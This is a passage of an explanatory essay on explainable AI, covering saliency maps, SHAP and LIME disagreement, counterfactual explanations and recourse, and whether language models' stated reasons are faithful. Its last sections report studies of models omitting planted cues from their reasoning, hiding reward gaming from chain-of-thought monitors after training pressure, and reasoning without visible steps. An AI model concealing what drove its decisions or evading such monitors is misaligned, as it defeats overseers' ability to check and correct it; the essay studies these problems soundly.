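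Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. So if a saliency map neatly outlines a lung, a radiologist cannot conclude from the outline alone that the network used the lung to reach its decision.

Later work has qualified these results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply arguing that the outcome depends on the images. In the reply's version of the test, each picture contains several objects, so that a trained network has something specific to pick out, and Guided Backpropagation passes. The same paper also reports that some common measures of faithfulness fail sanity checks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that in the original experiments some numerical measures separated the trained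 networks from the random ones even where the maps looked alike. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network. Rudin's husky and flute maps could pass and still be useless for telling the two labels apart.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan decision, with bankruptcy counting towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

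The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on a German credit dataset with twenty inputs. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But two of the gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

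When people were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the refused applicant, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives 0.70 and 0.60, SHAP with the usual baseline gives 0.45 and 0.35, and a gradient could give zero for both if the model uses cut-offs. All three results are calculated correctly from the same table, and a user who has not decided what to measure has no reason to prefer any of them. Reversed signs are more serious, because a reader who learns that bankruptcy counted in someone's favour will draw a different conclusion about the model.

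*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers choosing how much. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. When two maps disagree, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) advises radiologists not to simply believe the one that fits the diagnosis they expected. If one map highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image, the review recommends consulting the validation data, reporting the discrepancy to the vendor, and making an independent judgement.

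### What the scores cannot settle

Suppose a letter tells an applicant that debt added 0.20 to their risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this does not imply that less debt means less risk, though most people would infer that it does.

In the simplest case, a model with one input, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. Suppose two models both give an applicant with a debt of 20,000 a risk of 0.60, and both average 0.40 over all borrowers. Debt scores +0.20 in both models, even if risk near 20,000 rises with debt in one and falls in the other. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the score whether paying off some of the debt would lower the risk.

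The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any rule for reading the scores. For example, a rule might have to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise falling models at least 90% of the time, it cannot be guaranteed to recognise rising ones more than 10% of the time. Ignoring the scores and randomly guessing "falling" 90% of the time would do as well.

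The result depends on assumptions about the method, the baseline and the model. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and in a purely additive model each input's score must depend only on that input's own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to behave either way near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. If the model is known to be linear, the theorem does not apply and the scores give the right direction.

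This describes the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For sample cases, they shifted one input by up to a tenth of its range in each direction, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether the attributions could predict the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because they concentrate on the area around the case, but every method was close to guessing on images.

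People use SHAP to predict the effects of small changes, although it was designed to divide up the distance between a prediction and a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule has no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. That inference can fail even in a model with two inputs. Suppose low income raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.50 when debt is normal, and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.30 when debt is high. For someone with low income and high debt, the two effects of income average out to a score of zero.

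Their own remedy answers the question directly, though slowly, by running the model many times on cases near the one in question. Anyone who knows a limit on how fast the output can change can calculate how many runs are needed. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models sensitive to those pixels, with no false alarms.

In a version of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues work out when someone can learn about a model's outputs for other cases from an explanation of one case. The person already knows the output for that case and the type of model. If the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, they learn nothing from SHAP scores. The scores depend only on the average output and on cases that match the applicant exactly in at least one input. If the inputs are continuous measurements, a random sample will contain no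 exact matches, and a deep enough tree can give the people in the sample any predictions.

The same holds for an additive model whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP recovers each curve's height at the applicant's value, relative to the curve's average. This is often given as the method's greatest success, but one point on a curve doesn't reveal the rest of it. If the tree's depth is limited to *K* questions, however, it has at most 2ᴷ leaves and cannot fit every pattern, so the scores rule some patterns out. Gradients are likewise informative if they can change only gradually from case to case, but not if they can change arbitrarily fast.

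These results suggest a practical fix, which is to publish facts about the model's complexity or stability along with the scores. They also give some support to Rudin's view that explanations work best where they are needed least. But the mathematical limits allow models far too complex for anyone to read. A tree of depth 20 counts as bounded, though it can have over a million leaves. "Informative" is also a low standard, because an explanation can meet it by narrowing down the model's outputs only for cases almost identical to the one it explains.

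*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It scores groups of features instead. For the loan model, scores of 0.20 for low income, 0.10 for high debt and 0.50 for the two together would reproduce every row of the table. *Sum-of-Parts* builds the groups into the network during training, so the explanation is part of the model, and a lender could not simply add it to a black box it already owns.

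### Finding faults in an X-ray model

Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm when developers use them to explore data or debug code. The case for attributions is strongest in these uses, because developers can test any idea they get from the scores.

For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified about 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages collected separately, the model was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so someone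 comparing only the original test results would have chosen the model that did worse on new data.

In another experiment, they deliberately trained a model to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, and 12 of the students mentioned snow as something the model might be using. After the students also saw LIME's explanations, 25 did. The students answered the same questions twice, so some may have thought harder the second time, but the difference is large.

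People often oversimplify the best-known medical example. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on scans from two of them, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two, but 0.815 on scans from the third, in Indiana.

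The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognising the hospital. In their data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To test this, they trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it correctly classified more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems. Heat maps of this second network highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right.

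The maps therefore gave the researchers something specific to look for, but they came from a network trained to recognise hospitals, not pneumonia, so they do not show that the token drove any diagnosis. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem either. When the researchers divided scans into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The maps also did not reveal other clues. The team noticed the inverted colours and distinctive text on scans from Mount Sinai's emergency department only by looking through the images.

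The strongest evidence that the pneumonia network exploited such clues came from an experiment that used no maps. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospital systems or far more common at one. As the difference in rates grew, the network scored higher on new scans from the same hospitals and lower on scans from Indiana. With equal rates, it scored 0.739 at the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's scans and only 0.1% of the others showed pneumonia, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

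A hospital that wants to catch this kind of fault therefore needs scans from other hospitals more than it needs heat maps. Heat maps can help its engineers work out what went wrong, and a false lead wastes some of their time. But an applicant or patient who receives the same kind of explanation usually has no way to test it.

### Which questions an attribution can answer

A SHAP score is the part of the difference between an output and a stated baseline that the method assigns to an input. If software calculates the scores exactly and treats inputs as independent, a nonzero score proves that the model uses the input, because an input it ignores always scores zero. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the input. An expert with access to COMPAS could have used SHAP scores to establish that it used Eric Loomis's sex, but rerunning his answers with only the sex changed would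 have been simpler and would also have shown the effect on his score.

Scores for many cases can show a developer or auditor which inputs to examine. A saliency map can do the same for regions of an image, if the method has passed tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues on that type of network. The next step in both cases is to change the input and run the model again.

An attribution cannot show that an input deserves the weight it gets, and it leaves out the lender's threshold. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, which finds that such explanations are not enough to contest a decision.

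These scores can also mislead someone who wants to know what to do next. The refused applicant has a risk of 0.90, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. With normal debt, the model returns 0.30 and the applicant gets the loan. But SHAP assigns only 0.35 to high debt, and subtracting that from 0.90 leaves 0.55, which wrongly suggests that paying off the debt would not be enough. The result is too high because the combination of debt and income adds 0.50 to the risk, and SHAP assigns half of that to income, even though all of it disappears when the debt does.

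## Explanations that say what would have changed the outcome

The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant, "With normal debt, you would have got the loan." This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have changed the decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed an automated decision. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 but would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different output if certain inputs had different values and all the others stayed the same. Ideally the new values differ as little as possible from the old ones, so the explanation describes the closest case that gets the other decision.

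### Finding the closest case

To find that case, software looks for the altered inputs *x*′ that minimise

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the applicant's real inputs, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures distance. The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output. When λ is small, the cheapest solution is to change almost nothing and accept the penalty. The software then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to *y*′. This is much like training in reverse, since training keeps the records fixed and adjusts the model, while this search keeps the model fixed and adjusts one record.

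The result depends heavily on the distance measure *d*. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. The network gave a below-average prediction for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance as *d*, the explanation was that the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and a test score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. This distance measure treated a one-point change in either number as equally large, although a grade point moved the prediction much more than a test point.

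They recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person in the data and the median person:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

With this measure, the same student needed a test score of 34.9 and no change in grades. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

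### Two true explanations for one applicant

The imaginary lender's applicant could qualify in two ways. A normal income alone would lower the risk to 0.20, and normal debt alone would lower it to 0.30. Either risk is low enough for the loan.

Suppose an applicant would reach normal debt by paying off 6,000 and normal income by earning 4,000 more a year. If the MAD in the lender's records is 3,000 for debt and 1,000 for income, the debt change has a length of 2 and the income change a length of 4, so the software reports debt. If another lender used the same model but its customers' incomes varied more, with a MAD of 4,000, the income change would have a length of 1 and the software would report income. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that such scales are arbitrary from the applicant's point of view.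 How much other borrowers' incomes vary has little to do with how easily this applicant could earn more.

Whoever picks the explanation therefore influences what the applicant does next. An applicant due a pay rise next month would benefit from hearing about income but, if told only about debt, might struggle for a year to clear it. A lender that sells debt-consolidation loans has a reason to mention debt. Barocas and colleagues add that lenders also set interest rates. An explanation of how to get approved might describe how to get an expensive loan, and the applicant might never learn what would have qualified them for a cheaper one.

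### What the form promises

Counterfactuals have advantages over attribution scores. The scores wrongly suggested that normal debt would leave this applicant just above the threshold, whereas the lender can check a counterfactual exactly by running the model once. A counterfactual also fits in a sentence, works for a network with millions of parameters, and doesn't require the lender to publish the model.

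This kind of explanation can also expose mistakes in a file. Northpointe could have told Glenn Rodríguez what his COMPAS score would have been with a different answer to question 19, without revealing any weights. But this works only if the explanation covers the disputed fact. If a lender's record of high debt is wrong and its letter to the applicant mentions only income, the applicant won't learn that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

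Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which would help here, but each one reveals more of the model. Two are enough to reveal the imaginary lender's whole decision rule if the applicant assumes that someone with normal income and normal debt would also get the loan. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist methods that disclose this much.

### From an input to an action

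Researchers use *recourse* to mean a person's ability to reverse a bad decision by changing their situation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation, which aims to change a decision already made. Most objections to counterfactuals are about using them as advice for recourse.

Software can rule out impossible advice, such as getting younger, but then it may find nothing to recommend. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that a single unchangeable input can have this effect. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three things an applicant can change, requires three points, and deducts two for a past bankruptcy. Someone with a bankruptcy can never score more than one. The paper also proves that everyone has recourse if a linear model uses even one input that people can raise or lower without limit.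 That guarantee is weak in practice because the change needed may be unrealistic, such as raising one's income to a million a year.

Other changes are possible but unreasonable. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling someone with only a high school diploma to get a master's degree to qualify for a loan. Rudin argues that the best advice is whatever the person would find easiest, and that this differs from person to person. One applicant may find it easier to cut their debt by $5,000 and save 50% more, while another may find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week. Lenders can seldom find out which is easier, and the answer may change if a pay rise turns out to be harder to get than the applicant expected. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about each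 applicant's health, family and plans, but few people would want a lender to collect all that.

Even a sensible recommendation can fail because changing one input often changes others. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and the lender tells a refused applicant only that a higher income would have got them the loan. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse them again. The lender's statement was still true, because it assumed that the other inputs would stay the same.

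Ignoring these links can also make advice too demanding. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example of a model that grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Ordinary counterfactual advice would be to raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to get the loan ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000).

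Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, and use a causal model, a set of equations for how each input affects the others, to work out its consequences. In a test on German credit records, the ordinary method's advice to one 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people whom the credit model had rated as risky, the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. Their method was bound to do better, because it minimizes effort under the same causal model that they used to judge both methods. How much effort an applicant would actually save depends on whether that causal model is right.

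Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also note that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. These reasons justify the omission when people contest a decision, since correcting a wrongly recorded debt doesn't change anyone's salary, but they are a poor justification when the explanation serves as advice that may take years to follow.

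### When the applicant comes back

Lenders regularly retrain their models, for instance after a recession, so the lender may have a new model by the time the applicant has paid off the debt. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan whatever the current model predicts.

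Such a promise could be expensive. Someone who clears a bank debt by borrowing from a cousin has met the condition, and the lender would have to treat them as a 0.30 risk when the real risk may still be near 0.90. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that giving this kind of advice to many applicants can raise the average rate of default, which harms borrowers as well as lenders. Some decision-makers could not keep the promise at all, such as a company that has ten internships and has promised one to each of fifty people. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) covers cases in which many people seek recourse from one provider, so that one person's success can affect what others must do.

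Giving advice can also make the model obsolete. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company that screens software engineers and has found that good ones are often active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Once the model is retrained, it will no longer treat activity as a sign of skill, and the company will reject the people who followed its advice. A master's degree, by contrast, makes people better engineers, so later models will probably still reward it.

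In simulations, König and colleagues let applicants follow the advice, retrained the model on data that included them, and counted how many applicants it accepted. In a setting based on real college grades, acceptance fell by nearly 80% under both ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' causal method. Acceptance did not fall when the advice included only changes that improve applicants' real qualifications. These figures show how bad the problem can get, because the researchers had made superficial changes easier, so both failing methods recommended them.

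König and colleagues conclude that organisations should recommend only real improvements. To do so, a lender has to know what causes people to repay, which is harder than predicting who will. It would also have to withhold some true counterfactuals, including ones an applicant might need to contest the decision.

Applicants may also return after following only part of the advice. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that the new recommendations may conflict with the earlier ones, and suggests letting applicants disclose their previous applications to keep the advice consistent.

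### What useful advice can hide

Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals showed that their law-school network was biased against black students. For one black student, the closest counterfactual with an average prediction had a test score of 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. None of the white students' counterfactuals changed their race.

A method designed to give practical advice would not have shown this, because people can't change their race. It would presumably have given the black student a higher target score without mentioning race. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can hide a decision's dependence on race this way and lead people to believe they could have controlled the outcome. A lender's explanations reveal less about unfair treatment the more strictly it limits them to things applicants can change.

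Counterfactuals also leave out the reasons for a rule. An applicant who is told to "apply before midnight" can easily follow that advice, but still won't know why the lender cares about the time.

### Do people who get this advice succeed?

Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). The paper cites a survey of over 100 methods, which found that only 21% had been tested with users. Its experiments compared counterfactuals with *reason codes*, lists of the most important factors in a decision, similar to those American lenders already send to people they refuse.

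In the main experiment, 100 online participants played career counsellors for students whom a company had turned down for an internship. Each student had ratings in four skills. Participants saw either a counterfactual, which gave one set of ratings that would have got the student accepted, or a list of the three most important skills in order. They then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. They earned a bonus if the plan worked, and the bonus was larger if the plan took fewer semesters.

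| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The difference in success was small enough to be due to chance. A plan that followed the counterfactual exactly would always have succeeded, so the people with a counterfactual who failed had departed from it. The groups differed clearly in how they handled the timetable, which the algorithm did not take into account. When the recommended courses would take three semesters, most people with a counterfactual took them anyway, although a two-semester plan existed. People with reason codes more often found a faster plan. Even so, 74% of participants said they preferred counterfactuals. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the success rate,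 but reason codes still led to faster plans when the recommended courses didn't fit the timetable well.

The task favoured reason codes in one respect, because the hidden model added up weighted skill ratings. Improving any skill therefore always helped, and a ranking revealed much of the rule. But an applicant to the imaginary lender could not tell from the reason codes "income, debt" that fixing one of them is enough.

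The participants were also planning for fictional students, with a few cents at stake. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 real student loan borrowers. Telling borrowers that they could look up their credit score reduced late payments and raised their scores, but the experiment did not test advice about what to change.

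Neither study followed refused applicants who received a counterfactual, acted on it and applied again. Lenders could collect that evidence by recording what they advised, who came back, and who later repaid. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) provides statistical methods for records of the same people before and after they act. The paper treats reapplying as a new decision under conditions that may have changed. A lender using its methods would therefore estimate an applicant's chance of success instead of assuming that the old counterfactual still holds.

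## When a language model explains its own decision

People can ask a language model for its reasons. A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Suppose a recruiter gives one a job description and the CV of an applicant, Leila, and asks whether to interview her. The model returns "reject". When the recruiter asks why, it writes that Leila has one year of experience with SQL, a language for querying databases, and the job requires three. This explanation is much easier to read than attribution scores and, unlike them, allows follow-up questions.

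But those reasons are another output of the network. The model writes text one small piece at a time, running everything written so far through the network to produce each piece. When the recruiter asks for reasons, the model continues a text that contains the CV, the verdict and the question. It is very likely to write a sensible reason for rejecting Leila, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that this reason describes the computation behind the verdict. Herrera (2025) similarly argues in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that a system has not explained its reasoning merely by answering in ordinary language.

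Besides faithfulness and plausibility, Herrera considers *truthfulness*, which is agreement with the facts. The explanation Leila gets could be truthful, because she does have only one year of SQL, and plausible, because recruiters care about experience. It would still be unfaithful if the model had rejected her for a two-year gap in her employment, and a recruiter could not detect this by checking the explanation against her CV.

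### Reasons before and after the verdict

If a model gives its verdict first and then writes its reasons, those reasons are a justification. They cannot have contributed to the verdict, but they may still correctly describe what caused it.

When a model writes its reasons before its answer, those reasons are called a *chain of thought*. AI companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains, because working step by step improves answers to hard problems. The chain is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so the written steps can affect that answer. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be a faithful explanation than reasons written afterward, but the model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

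*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) collects evidence that the steps a model writes out often differ from the computation that produces its answer. For instance, a model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm when it is 13 cm, then use 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have reached the right one in some other way.

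In another case, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that the model was not relying on that step. That conclusion may be too strong, because they also report that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that when researchers block one route, another can take over. Similarly, Leila's lack of SQL and her employment gap might each have been enough to get her rejected. Removing only one would then not change the decision, even though both were real reasons.

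### How a model adds 36 and 59

Simple arithmetic gives a clear example of a false self-explanation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the internal steps that contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, using something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". Another part worked out the last digit. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95.

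When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Barez and colleagues point out that this description leaves out the lookup. It correctly explains how to add numbers, but it is wrong about what the network did.

The model probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate process that only had to give correct results. Similarly, texts about hiring often contain phrases like "insufficient experience", so a model that has learned from them can give that reason whether or not experience affected its decision.

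### Testing with a planted cue

Tracing a network's internal steps is slow, specialised work. For most decisions nobody knows the real causes, so nobody can mark the stated reasons right or wrong. Researchers get around this by adding one cause themselves:

1. Ask the model a question several times and note its usual answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, such as "the answer is C", and change nothing else.
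3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cue's answer. The cue must have caused these switches, apart from a few that would have happened by chance.
4. Count how often the stated reasons in those cases mention the cue.

If the cue changes the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the reasons mention it for 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the cue didn't change the answers to them.

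The best-known early version of this experiment is by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their explanations, the models gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern.

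Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to newer models that write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem included the cue "the answer is 4", and the model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

Training a model to reason seems to help. According to Barez and colleagues, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. But DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in another study, so the rate evidently depends on the cues and questions as well as the model. An employer therefore can't use either figure to estimate how many of its rejection letters are faithful.

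A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. It shows that the model's stated reasons left out a cue that changed its answer, whereas reasons that mention the cue may still leave out other causes.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes. They conclude that, by this standard, a chain of thought alone is not enough to make a model interpretable. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. They would still use chains of thought to communicate with people, but would add tests of whether the steps affect the answer.

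Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network computes many things at once, and any readable account must leave most of them out. In their experiments, many of the chains of thought that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half for some models. When they gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the cue appeared in the chain of thought much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

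Suppose a previous reviewer has left the note "not a strong candidate" on Leila's file. The note might lead the model to write mainly about her weaknesses, without mentioning the note, and those written reasons might then lead it to reject her. The reasons would be a cause of the rejection, so they would pass a test in which researchers edit them and check whether the verdict changes. They would fail a cue test because they leave out the note.

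Both sides accept that a chain of thought omits a lot, and Barez and colleagues do not demand an account of every internal step. They disagree about how much it matters when the chain of thought omits something that changed the answer. A developer who wants to know roughly how a model handles CVs may be able to accept such an omission. Leila can't, because the note is what she would want to challenge. A three-sentence rejection letter also has much less room for causes than the chains of thought in these experiments.

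### When a model has to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper about overseeing AI systems, takes a more hopeful view of written reasoning and calls reading chains of thought imperfect but promising. The best argument for this view applies to hard tasks, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The text is then part of the computation, and the model could not have reached the answer without it.

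In tests, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading a model's chain of thought is an effective way to detect misbehaviour (*Monitoring Monitorability*). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that it can work far better than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. Detecting misbehaviour is easier than explaining a decision, though, because a single suspicious sentence may be enough to raise an alarm, while an explanation has to identify the grounds for the decision.

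The argument from hard tasks also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, while the earlier models they tested had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

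*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and reached a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

A recruiter can read a CV in a few minutes. Minutes spent on competition maths may not be equivalent to minutes spent reading CVs, but current models can probably screen one applicant easily without written steps. The argument from hard tasks therefore gives Leila little assurance. The reasons she receives could still be true, since a model that can manage without written steps may use them anyway.

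Models will probably continue to do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without a chain of thought when they have lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

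OpenAI found that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. If an employer told a model not to discuss age in its reasoning, the model might comply but still let age affect its decision. The absence of age from the text would therefore not be evidence that the model had ignored the applicant's age.

Training a model to write better-looking reasons can have a similar result. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought itself. The model sometimes gamed the scoring of its tasks, and the share of these cases that its chain of thought didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its gaming about as often. The effect may depend on the strength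 of the pressure, because OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training and found no clear loss, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A company that sells hiring software should still be careful about training its model to give reasons that satisfy its lawyers.

Other training may improve matters. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output, and report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But a chain of thought can carry more information without giving better reasons. One that contained only "I will reject her" would be enough to predict the verdict perfectly.

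### Was SQL the real reason?

The employer can test the explanation Leila received by changing her application and running the model again. Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so one run of each version is not enough. Imaginary results from 20 runs might look like this:

| Version of Leila's application | Rejections in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As she sent it | 18 |
| Three years of SQL instead of one | 17 |
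| No gap in employment | 5 |
| Three years of SQL and no gap | 2 |

Three years of SQL would have made almost no difference to Leila, while removing the gap would usually have got her an interview. The explanation mentions only SQL, so it leaves out the main reason. The last row is needed to check whether either reason was enough by itself. If the first three versions had each led to 18 rejections and the last to 2, too little SQL experience and the gap would each have been enough for a rejection, and the explanation would have given one of two real reasons.

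If SQL were the real reason, the second row would have shown a large drop, and changes to facts that the explanation doesn't mention would have had little effect. The model should also treat other applicants the same way. If it regularly recommends interviews for people with one year of SQL and otherwise similar CVs, one year of SQL is not the whole reason for rejecting Leila. Only the employer or an auditor can check this, because Leila does not have the other CVs. They would also need the same model version and instructions that were used when it rejected her.

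The employer could run a cue test here too, by adding the note "not a strong candidate" to a sample of files, finding the cases in which it changes the verdict from interview to rejection, and counting how often the written reasons mention it. If they seldom do, recruiters should not trust the reasons to reveal what influenced a verdict. Frequent mentions would be encouraging, but the model might still leave out a less conspicuous influence, such as a gap in employment.

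Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions help, so a recruiter could ask the model whether the gap affected its verdict. The recruiter should also ask about a fact that made no difference to the verdict when the employer changed it. If the model answers yes to both questions, its answers can't be used to tell which fact mattered.

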